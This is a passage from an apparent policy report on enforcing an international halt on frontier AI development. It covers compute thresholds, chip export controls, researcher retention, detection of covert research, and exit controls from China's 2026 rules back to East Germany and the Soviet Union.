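Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for computing budgets in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The transformer and a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data account for 88 per cent of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of both grows with size. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing could slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, because a method that is very useful at full scale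 may look ordinary in a small test.

The two studies seem to conflict because Barnett measured how much computing it took to invent something, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the invention helped in training runs of different sizes. The transformer fits both accounts, since its inventors needed very little computing but most of its value appeared in much larger runs. A laboratory with 16 chips could therefore invent the next transformer without recognizing its value.

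However, this protects a halt less than it first appears to. The "small" experiments in Gundlach and colleagues' study used a tiny fraction of the computing power that the agreement leaves unmonitored. In 24 days, sixteen H100s could reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the estimated gain was 3,360-fold. An unmonitored cluster is therefore large enough to benefit from the past innovations they studied, and the agreement would hide only future innovations whose advantage appears in still larger runs.

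The extrapolation is also very long. Ho points out that it starts from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment on training data or study innovations after 2023. At their overall rate of progress, 2.1-fold a year, the hundredfold margin would last 6.2 years. Even that rate depends partly on computing budgets that grew about fourfold a year, so a host state that could not enlarge its training runs should progress more slowly.

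Scher notes that the extent to which computing power limits frontier research is not publicly established. If it does limit research, a chip shortage would make emigrants with experience of full-scale training more valuable to a host state, because they would waste fewer runs. Denying computing power would then reduce what emigrants could do overall but give the host state more reason to recruit those with this experience.

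### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which gives some idea of how denial works in practice. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The United States later restricted the H800 too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that the training took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million chip-hours on better chips. The paper concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target.

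Some people doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". V3 was also far beyond the reach of a small cluster, since its 2.8 million chip-hours of training would take about two months on 2,000 chips but 20 years on 16. Still, the controls left China with enough chips for skilled people to come close to the frontier. In 2025, after three years of restrictions, Scher and colleagues estimated that China was about six months behind.

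Barnett expects such controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough hardware for the experiments. He infers this from the 36 innovations he studied, not from measurements of Chinese research, but DeepSeek supports the inference, since five of the 17 innovations he lists for V3 came from the company itself.

Smugglers have also moved restricted chips into China despite the controls, and Chinese companies have rented chips abroad that they could not import. China has begun to make notable AI chips of its own. The draft agreement would have the most effect on this last source, because China would be a signatory and would have to refuse sales to host states. A host state would then have no large supplier and would have to build its own chip industry from almost nothing.

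Smuggling would remain a problem because chips are small and expensive. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million, which a wealthy government could easily afford. The agreement would have inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and would count a broken chip as working until they certified its destruction. For chips outside large clusters, signatories need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. If smuggling proved impossible to stop, Scher and colleagues suggest banning AI chip production altogether.

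### Chips already in the Gulf

Denying chips works best against a state that has not yet bought any. The Gulf states have been buying them, and the United States has approved sales of advanced chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If either country stayed outside the agreement, Article VI would stop new deliveries, but the country would have no duty to register the chips it already had or admit inspectors. To deal with those chips, signatories would have only the economic pressure and protective actions in Article XII.

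A host state's stock of chips would shrink as they aged, but probably not fast enough to deny computing power to researchers who moved there. Suppose the state starts with 10,000 H100s and loses a fifth of them every year. After five years it would have about 3,300, which could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in nine days. If algorithms improved threefold a year in the meantime, that run would achieve as much as one 243 times larger using the original methods, a gain that would far outweigh the loss of chips.

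Signatories would therefore have to negotiate with these states before the agreement took effect, while those states still wanted more chips. Sellers could deliver chips only to buyers that accept monitoring, or keep the chips under the control of a company based in a signatory country. Every large sale without such conditions makes the buyer a more attractive employer for researchers who want to leave.

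### Computing as a reason to stay

Scher and colleagues present monitored chips mainly as an incentive for states. Members may own AI chips and use them for permitted work, while non-members cannot buy more. Member states could make a similar offer to researchers, which would complement denying computing power to those who leave. In the invented example, making research abroad worthless left the researcher indifferent between leaving and staying, so even a small improvement in the research available at home would have persuaded them to stay.

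There is little direct evidence that denying computing power to researchers who leave would keep them at home, since the 2019 survey of AI researchers did not separate equipment from pay and colleagues. The policy would at least be cheap, because companies already own the chips and would have fewer uses for them after a halt. If signatories set aside 100,000 H100s for 5,000 researchers, each would have 20, enough for about 25 runs a year of 10^22 FLOP each.

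However, a host state with 1,000 chips and 50 recruits could also offer 20 chips per researcher, and it could let the recruits pool them for a single run too large to be legal at home. Access to computing at home is a strong inducement to stay only if signatories keep host states very short of chips.

The offer would also appeal to some researchers more than others. The technical body can approve runs even above 10^24 FLOP for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, so someone who wants to apply AI to other problems might have better facilities at home than anywhere abroad. Someone who invents training methods would get much less from the offer, because runs above 10^22 FLOP can only use methods on the approved list, which would not include a new one. Below that size the researcher could run experiments without approval, but prohibited research would still be a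 crime, and inspectors would have good reason to look closely at a former frontier developer's use of 20 chips.

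## Detecting recruitment and covert work

Money and chips may keep most researchers at home, but a signatory also needs to know whom a host state has recruited and who is already doing prohibited research. In the decision rule, better detection raises p, the chance that the home state catches and punishes a researcher. It also gives officials time to make a counter-offer before someone leaves, and it helps the coalition identify which host states are assembling teams.

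### What a departure leaves to be seen

A laboratory abroad that wants to hire a researcher who trains language models in a signatory state must first contact her, perhaps through a former colleague. Hardly anyone else knows at this point, so she is the best source, provided she knows which agency to tell and expects no trouble for telling it. The laboratory then offers terms and perhaps an advance, which leaves a bank record. She may visit the laboratory, but researchers travel so often for conferences and family that one trip is weak evidence of recruitment. Her resignation is much easier to notice. After she moves, her name may disappear from published papers, while the laboratory hires more people and buys or rents chips.

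Someone who secretly works for the laboratory from home does not travel or resign. The remaining signs are their contacts, payments and computing use, and anything colleagues or family notice.

Scher lists 28 ways to check for restricted research or make it harder. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop models, algorithms and data from spreading. The table matches some of these methods to the stages of a researcher's departure, and adds the employment monitoring suggested in the draft agreement.

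| Stage | What there is to see | Methods that could pick it up | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | Messages and meetings | The researcher's own report; interviews | That a host state is recruiting, and whom it wants |
| Agreement on terms | Payments | Financial intelligence | A link to an employer, but not the kind of work |
| Visit or move | Travel records | Intelligence gathering | Where the researcher is |
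| Resignation | A change of employer | Employment monitoring; auditors | That the researcher has left a permitted post |
| New work begins | No more publications | Monitoring of scientific literature | That officials have a question to ask |
| Research abroad | Hiring and rented chips | Intelligence gathering; whistleblowers | With an insider's account, what the laboratory is doing |

Nothing before the last stage proves that anyone has done prohibited research. Each sign also has an ordinary explanation, since people change jobs, take consulting fees and stop publishing for many reasons. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but the bank, the employer and the journal each hold only one, so somebody has to combine them.

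### What each method can establish

Employment monitoring is probably the cheapest place to start. If a tenth of the 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies changed jobs each year, officials would have 500 moves to look into. If 15 of those moves were to host states, about 3 per cent of the total would matter. An agency could follow up each move with a phone call and a check with the new employer, but this would not detect a researcher who kept a permitted job and did covert work in the evenings.

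Auditors can see what happens inside a declared organisation. Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor in a former AI laboratory could notice that a project had drifted toward restricted research, or that four members of one team had resigned in the same month. Scher also suggests having five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that they know of no restricted research. He expects this to be cheap but useless against a competent adversary.

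Interviews can reveal things that leave no record, such as a recruiter's approach over dinner. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that employees who have agreed to lie may struggle to do so convincingly, because inspectors can compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear how often this would work. Interviews are most useful when officials already have something to compare the answers with.

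Most of these methods cannot be relied on abroad, because a host state need not admit auditors or allow interviews with its residents. Intelligence agencies can work without its cooperation by intercepting communications, tracing money and recruiting human sources. Scher thinks intelligence gathering and whistleblowers would be the most effective ways to find covert projects. But he expects AI research to be harder to find than earlier weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are data centres and chips, and research needs relatively few chips.

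The coalition would also depend heavily on what American and Chinese intelligence agencies chose to share. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of its own inspectors, according to Baker and colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and North Korea's undeclared plutonium as cases where intelligence from governments helped the IAEA. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each has an interest in catching the other. This is less reassuring when the suspect is a close partner of either country, because that country may prefer to settle the matter quietly.

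A search could prove suspected covert work, because researchers write down their ideas and experiments. Scher proposes international warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so. Under the draft agreement, inspecting the two founders, the United States and China, would be even harder, because the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus and either country could block a search of its own sites.

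Scher puts sting operations, in which officials would pose as recruiters and see who accepted, last among the methods for detecting covert projects. A sting can establish that someone is willing to do prohibited work, but not that a covert project has tried to recruit them. Stings would probably also damage a better source of evidence, which is what researchers tell the authorities about the offers they receive. Researchers have less reason to speak frankly if they suspect that any offer may come from the police.

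### Why screening can only begin an inquiry

If covert work is rare, a government that tests every researcher will mostly flag people who are not doing it, even if the test is usually right. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands. Suppose that a signatory screens 50,000 people, of whom 50 are doing covert work, and that the test is right about 95 per cent of each group. It would correctly flag about 48 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 2,500 of the others, so only about one flagged person in 54 would be doing covert work.

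In general, the share of flagged people who are doing covert work is

sb / (sb + (1 − t)(1 − b))

where b is the share of everyone tested who is doing covert work, s is the chance that the test flags such a person, and t is the chance that it clears an innocent one. Here b is 0.001, and s and t are both 0.95, so the answer is 1.9 per cent. Catching all 50 would hardly help, because nearly all the errors come from the innocent group. For half the flagged people to be guilty, the test would have to clear innocent people 99.9 per cent of the time.

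Officials could test the flagged people again, or test a smaller group to begin with.

| Procedure | Covert workers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people doing covert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test of 50,000 people | 48 | 2,498 | 1.9% |
| A second test of those flagged | 45 | 125 | 27% |
| A third test of those flagged twice | 43 | 6 | 87% |
| One test of 5,000 people, including all 50 | 48 | 248 | 16% |

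The second and third rows assume that the tests make unrelated errors. Repeating the same test would clear far fewer innocent people, because someone flagged for anxiety or for having relatives in a host state will probably be flagged again. A useful second step has to draw on different evidence, such as bank records or computing logs from the person's employer. Gathering that evidence requires an investigation, which is slower and more intrusive than a test.

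No known test of honesty comes close to 95 per cent in this setting. The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Research Council, found 57 studies good enough to use in estimating its accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so the examiner could ask about one known event. In those conditions the polygraph did much better than chance but was far from perfect. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know whether there is an event to ask about, and the committee concluded that accuracy would almost certainly be lower.

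The committee worked through an example with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees, the same rate of one in a thousand. It assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail. If they required stronger signs of deception before failing anyone, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The committee judged this choice unacceptable, and advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed follow-up, not as grounds for action against an employee.

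Its review also describes some evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe guilty, may show the bodily responses that examiners expect of liars. If a signatory suspected foreign-born researchers more than others, polygraph results might appear to confirm the suspicion.

Scher would still fund research on lie detection, since even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. The National Research Council found that polygraphs may deter wrongdoing and bring out confessions among people who believe they work. But it also warned that agencies can lose skilled staff who fail the test despite telling the truth, or who fear they will, and a signatory wants its researchers to stay by choice. If the first test in the example led even 2 per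 cent of the 2,500 innocent people to emigrate, the signatory would lose 50 researchers, as many as were doing covert work.

### How hidden programmes came to light

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had helped make about nuclear fission. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. He was right about the secrecy, but his letter was not the only reason for the programme that followed, because Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research.

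Flerov could infer something from physicists' silence because they normally published. Under a halt, thousands of AI researchers would stop publishing on training methods at once because the law required it, so their silence would mean nothing. The method would work better on researchers who had moved to permitted topics, published on them for a while and then stopped, and on scientists in a non-signatory country, where no ban on publishing applies. If several specialists in one country stopped publishing within a year, an analyst would have good reason to ask why. The IAEA already collects scientific papers as part of its inspection work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI.

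The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden far longer. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it through Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian organisation. Western governments had suspicions, especially after a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. They learned how large the programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more of it.

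Informants exposed weapons work in Iraq that inspectors had missed, but one later misled governments about its weapons. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere. After the war, information from a defector helped inspectors find the enrichment equipment. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over many documents and admitted more about its biological weapons. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its stocks. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that Iraq still had such weapons, but found no stockpiles. One of their most influential sources, an Iraqi in Germany code-named Curveball, had given a false account of mobile biological laboratories.

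Insiders supplied the decisive information in the Soviet case and much of it in Iraq, but an insider's false story also helped mislead two governments. Under a halt, an informer's report is probably the best evidence a signatory could hope for about a laboratory abroad, but it needs independent confirmation before anyone acts on it. Confirmation matters most when the response could be sabotage or a military strike, which the draft agreement allows as a last resort.

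### How many people would have to keep the secret

One argument for relying on insiders is that a violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of n people has an independent chance q of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. If a covert project had that many people and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 50 people it would be 39 per cent, and with 10 it would be about 10 per cent.

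The Soviet programme is a reason not to trust this calculation too much. By most accounts it employed tens of thousands of people, and more than fifteen years passed between the convention and Pasechnik's defection. Hundreds of thousands of person-years therefore produced one senior informer. The staff were vetted and watched, they had no safe way to report, and few could leave the country. Pasechnik defected on a trip to France. The number of people who know thus matters less than whether any of them can report safely, and a signatory that stopped its researchers from travelling would remove one way to do so.

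Covert AI work could also involve far fewer people than developing a frontier model. A researcher who works remotely for a foreign employer may have no colleagues at home who know about it. As AI systems take over more of the research, a project would need fewer staff, which Baker and colleagues recognise as a weakness of any detection method that relies on people. They note that some humans would probably remain, such as managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres. They also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering to refuse prohibited work and report it, though someone could remove that training.

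### Rewards and asylum for informers

Scher takes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme as a model. The programme offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties their information helps the government collect, protects their anonymity and forbids retaliation. It has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

A reward set as a percentage of the fine works for securities fraud because the guilty company pays one. A host state running a secret laboratory would not pay a fine, and neither would a signatory running its own, so the coalition would have to promise a fixed sum. In the invented example, a host state pays a recruit $3 million a year. A recruit who expected to stay five more years would give up $15 million by exposing the laboratory, and might also face prison or worse. A $20 million reward would still be tiny compared with a retention scheme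 that costs $10 billion a year.

Large rewards would tempt some people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues would pay only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently. That rule would have been sensible for Curveball, the informant who made up claims about Iraqi biological weapons. Scher and colleagues are more hesitant about offering rewards, because a government may see them as paying its citizens to defect. This objection is strongest between the United States and China, because the agreement needs their cooperation, and weaker for a host state that never joined.

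Asylum would matter more than money to informers who expect their own government to punish them or their relatives. The draft agreement extends protection to families, and Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other high technology. They add that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment or supplementary agreement, since exposing an AI project may not qualify someone for refugee status.

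Asylum would also give emigrants who regret leaving a way to return. Each return would give the coalition a witness and deprive the host state of a skilled researcher. But emigrants will hesitate if they expect to be prosecuted for what they did abroad. The draft forbids prosecution in retaliation for a report, but it is unclear whether this would protect informers from prosecution for their own part in the research. A signatory could settle the question by promising immunity to anyone who returns with evidence before investigators have identified the laboratory.

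Informers in a signatory state need a private way to talk to someone outside their government. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could watch its employees' computers and block their messages. They propose that relevant employees regularly visit a nearby office that foreign inspectors have secured. If every visit is the same length, nobody can pick out the informer. During the visit, employees could also read what their employer has declared about their work and say whether it is accurate. This could expose a false declaration even if the employees had not known of any violation.

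### What the China Initiative cost

Monitoring researchers can also drive them away, and the best recent evidence comes from the United States. In November 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage for China. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, argued that Beijing used researchers and graduate students as "non-traditional collectors" of technology. In April 2021, he said the FBI had about 2,000 open cases of economic espionage linked to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). In almost three years, the department had prosecuted 12 people at academic institutions under the initiative, and four had been convicted. The open cases covered far more than universities, so these figures do not give a success rate, but few academic investigations seem to have reached court.

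The Daily Northwestern (2025) cites an MIT Technology Review analysis of 77 China Initiative cases with at least 150 defendants. About 75 per cent of the cases had not led to a conviction by December 2021, though that share would include cases still open. By then prosecutors had turned from espionage to "research integrity", which often meant failure to disclose Chinese affiliations on grant applications. They charged Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, whose laboratory closed and research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021. The government dropped all charges a year later. *'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) reports that a judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of defrauding two federal agencies, although he did not escape punishment entirely. The Justice Department dropped the initiative's name in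 early 2022.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studied how this affected scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, using the university addresses on their published papers to see who had moved abroad. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, summarised the version that appeared in a scientific journal in 2023. Its summary, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, reports that 900 such scientists left the country in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose by 75 per cent after the initiative began.

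Departures were already rising before 2018, so the initiative did not cause the whole increase. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and the number had grown by roughly 6.6 per cent a year since 2010. At that pace, about 1,800 would have left in 2021, some 800 fewer than did. Those 800 also had other reasons to leave, including the pandemic, hostility toward Asian Americans and China's growing spending on science. Even if only a quarter of them left because of the initiative, that would be 200 people in one year, compared with the two dozen academics it prosecuted in total.

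If China joined the halt, only the scientists who left for countries other than China would be a concern. SCCEI puts their share of departures at 52 per cent in 2010 and 33 per cent in 2021, but their number rose from about 470 to about 870. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a centre for computer vision and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, was among those who went to China, where he later became dean of an AI institute at Peking University.

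Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Those who felt afraid were more likely to have considered leaving, even after the analysis allowed for age, field and other differences. People with strong feelings may have been the most willing to answer, and Xie and colleagues warn that their sample probably exaggerates the initiative's effect. They also stress that the number who had actually returned to China was very small relative to all Chinese-American scientists.

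Scientists who stayed could still withdraw from public funding. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wished to avoid applying for them. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined a parallel set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States. It found that life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues later published less and had less influence. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper had lost their NIH funding for several years. The retention payments and monitored computing that a signatory might offer would also not reach a researcher who avoids public money.

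Nobody can count the thefts that the initiative may have deterred, so its benefits are harder to measure than its costs. The same would be true of a programme to monitor AI researchers, and officials would be tempted to assume that it was working.

### How monitoring can cause departures

In the invented bell-curve example, the government held departures to 3 per cent, or 150 of 5,000 people, by making the average researcher $1.88 million better off at home than abroad. If monitoring then makes life at home worse for everyone by the equivalent of $100,000, the decision rule implies that about 188 people leave. Better detection can bring departures back to 150 by lowering the value of leaving by the same $100,000. This takes a rise of one percentage point in the chance of punishment if the penalty is $10 million, or ten points if it is $1 million.

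But monitoring would burden some researchers more than others. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 are foreign-born and feel the monitoring as a loss of $1 million each, because officials question them more often and their colleagues begin to avoid them. Departures from this group alone would rise from 30 to about 190. Even with the heavier penalty, the chance of punishment would have to rise by ten percentage points to offset that loss.

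Monitoring at home also does little to deter people who expect to be safe abroad, where p may be close to zero. Better detection makes covert work at home riskier without making emigration much riskier, so some researchers who would have worked in secret may move instead. That could leave the signatory worse off, because it can still question and arrest someone who works remotely from home. The signatory would fare better if the host state had no chips, since the researcher might then accomplish less abroad.

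### Safeguards

Scher warns that governments could misuse his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers automated checks that pass only suspicious material to a human. An AI reviewing a laboratory's code, for example, might report that it contains a new training algorithm without showing inspectors the code. Baker and colleagues would limit interviews to questions both governments have agreed on in advance, so that employees can tell their own government if a foreign official asks for anything more.

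The draft agreement lets a researcher's home state observe interviews to prevent misconduct by American or Chinese officials. This protects the researcher from the foreign interviewer but makes it almost impossible to accuse the home government while its representative is in the room. A signatory would need observed interviews for routine questions and the private visits that Baker and colleagues propose for anyone with something to report.

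How officials choose whom to interview could matter as much as what they ask. If they interviewed everyone on a frontier model's credit list, or drew names from it at random, an invitation would not imply suspicion. Choosing people by birthplace or family ties would repeat what scientists resented in the China Initiative. It would also detect recruitment poorly, because recruiters seek people for their skills, and people with the right skills come from many countries.

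Disclosure rules also need care. Of the 445 researchers in the survey by Xie and colleagues who meant to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms. A halt would create many new forms, covering employment, foreign contacts and research plans. Signatories could let researchers correct an omission within a few months without penalty, and prosecute only people who had done prohibited work. This would also encourage researchers who had not reported a recruiter's first message to report later ones.

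## Exit permits and travel bans

A government can also stop researchers from leaving. In the decision rule, an exit control raises M, the cost of moving, and a ban that nobody could evade would keep researchers at home regardless of the pay and research available abroad. The draft agreement includes no such measure, but China, which would have to be one of its founders, already controls the travel of some of its AI staff.

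### China's controls since 2025

In March 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, but did not ban them from going. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* attributes the advice to concerns about data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their foreign trips, but did not always need approval.

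*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times based on unnamed sources, reports that by May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before going abroad. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned firms. Officials were now extending them to people at private firms, whom they chose by importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. The sources could not say how many people this covered.

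In late September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to relatives. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. A researcher whose family must stay behind is much more likely to come back, so this could raise M more than any rule that applies only to the researcher.

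Only one of the measures in the table is published law.

| Date | Measure | Who it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Advice against visiting the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Bar on leaving China | Two founders of the start-up Manus | Press reports |
| May 2026 | Approval before foreign travel | Selected people at private AI firms | Unnamed sources |
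| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen | Published regulation |
| 28 September 2026 | Approval before relatives travel | Families of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

### The Manus founders

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as research and coding. The company, then a Beijing start-up, launched the agent in March 2025 and moved its headquarters and team to Singapore that July. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese ministries began to investigate the sale in January 2026, according to 이's South Korean newspaper article *20억달러 인수 뒤집고 출국까지 통제… 중국의 AI 인재 ‘방어전’*. In March they called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them and stopped them from leaving. On 27 April, China's economic planning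 agency ordered the parties to undo the sale.

The company had already left China, and the authorities could keep the two men in the country only because they had come back. The authorities lifted the bans once the dispute was over. On 8 October, Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* reported, citing an unnamed source, that both men could travel again. Xiao had been in Singapore on 28 September to launch a new version of the product. By then Tencent and other investors had bought Manus back from Meta, and the company was hiring for 17 posts, all in Beijing.

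The bans therefore lasted no more than about seven months, and they probably helped Beijing reverse a sale. They provide little evidence about whether a state could hold researchers for decades. Manus also builds on other companies' models, so few of its staff would have been doing work that the draft agreement restricts.

### What the September rules allow

China's cabinet, the State Council, approved the new rules on 29 June and published them on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Article 4, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets officials keep a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

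- The citizen has served a spell of administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts six months to three years.
- The citizen has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban lasts six months to three years from the day he or she returns to China.
- The citizen has broken rules on exporting goods or technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no limit on the length of this ban.

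The technology ground matters most to AI researchers. The commerce ministry or another central department decides, and the text requires no conviction or court order. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note by a Japanese body that advises exporters, connects Article 4 with the Manus case and concludes that the article gives such bans a clear legal basis.

The order does not require researchers in general to apply for permission to leave. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it as adding no new system of exit approval, and say officials may not hold someone solely because of an occupation or employer. If they are right, the order provides no obvious basis for the approvals reported in May. Those approvals may rest on other rules, but no such rules appear in the press reports.

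China may soon widen what counts as a violation. It has proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Work that is already public would stay exempt. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether even a conversation could count as exporting controlled technology, and to review the legal position before an employee joins a foreign competitor. On a strict reading, a researcher could break the rules by explaining an unpublished training method at a job interview abroad.

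Officials must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that officials define national security so broadly that people could easily lose even these protections. China's internet regulator replied that the rules do not target ordinary travellers. No one can test either claim yet because the order has been in force for only a few weeks.

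### Whether fewer researchers have left

No published data show that China's controls have reduced departures. The government has not released the list of people who need approval or the number of refusals. The closest evidence is a Carnegie Endowment study of authors at a leading AI conference, reported second-hand in EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*. The study found that more Chinese-educated researchers were building their careers at home. But its data are from 2025, before the approvals and the new rules, and better pay and laboratories could explain the change.

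A later study would also lack a natural comparison group, because listed people are few and unusual. Conference papers record where people work, so they would not show the short visits that make up many of the trips China now controls. To show whether permits keep researchers at home, a study would have to establish how many listed people wanted to emigrate, and those people have good reason to keep that private.

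### East Germany before and after the Wall

Between 1949 and August 1961, about 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West, or about 225,000 a year from a population of about 17 million. West Germany counted about 17,000 engineers and technicians among those who arrived from 1954 to 1961. In December 1957 the East German government tightened its passport law and made leaving without permission a crime. Departures fell from about 262,000 in 1957 to 144,000 in 1959, then rose to 199,000 in 1960. The border inside Berlin was still open, and most people who fled after 1957 crossed there.

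The government closed that gap by building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. About 21,000 people left in 1962, almost 90 per cent fewer than in 1960. Between August 1961 and the end of 1988, about 600,000 people left, or some 22,000 a year. Most had permission, and many were pensioners whom the state was content to let go.

At East Germany's emigration rate before the Berlin Wall, a group of 5,000 researchers would lose more than 600 people in ten years. At the rate after the Wall was built, it would lose about 65, well under the 150 who might be able to start a frontier project. Exit controls can therefore reduce emigration enough for a halt, at least among ordinary people. Researchers would be harder to keep than the average East German because host states would try to recruit them individually, but a signatory would not have to let them leave at retirement if their skills were still current.

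At least 140 people died at the Berlin Wall, according to the memorial there. East Germany also made money by letting people leave. West Germany paid, mostly in goods, for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners. Similarly, a signatory short of money might be tempted to sell a researcher's exit permit to a rich host state.

East Germany's exit controls collapsed after Hungary stopped cooperating. Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it within weeks. Exit controls under a halt would have the same weakness. A researcher allowed to attend a conference in another signatory country could fly on to a host state, unless that signatory also checked departures.

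### Soviet exit visas and the education tax

The Soviet Union required anyone who wanted to leave to get an exit visa, and applicants often lost their jobs. Officials refused many of them, saying they knew state secrets. Alexander Lerner, a leading specialist in cybernetics, applied in 1971 and did not get out until 1988. The exit control kept him in the country for those 17 years, but the Soviet Union got little research from him in that time. That would be a drawback for a state that wants its scientists' research, but much less of one under a halt meant to stop certain research.

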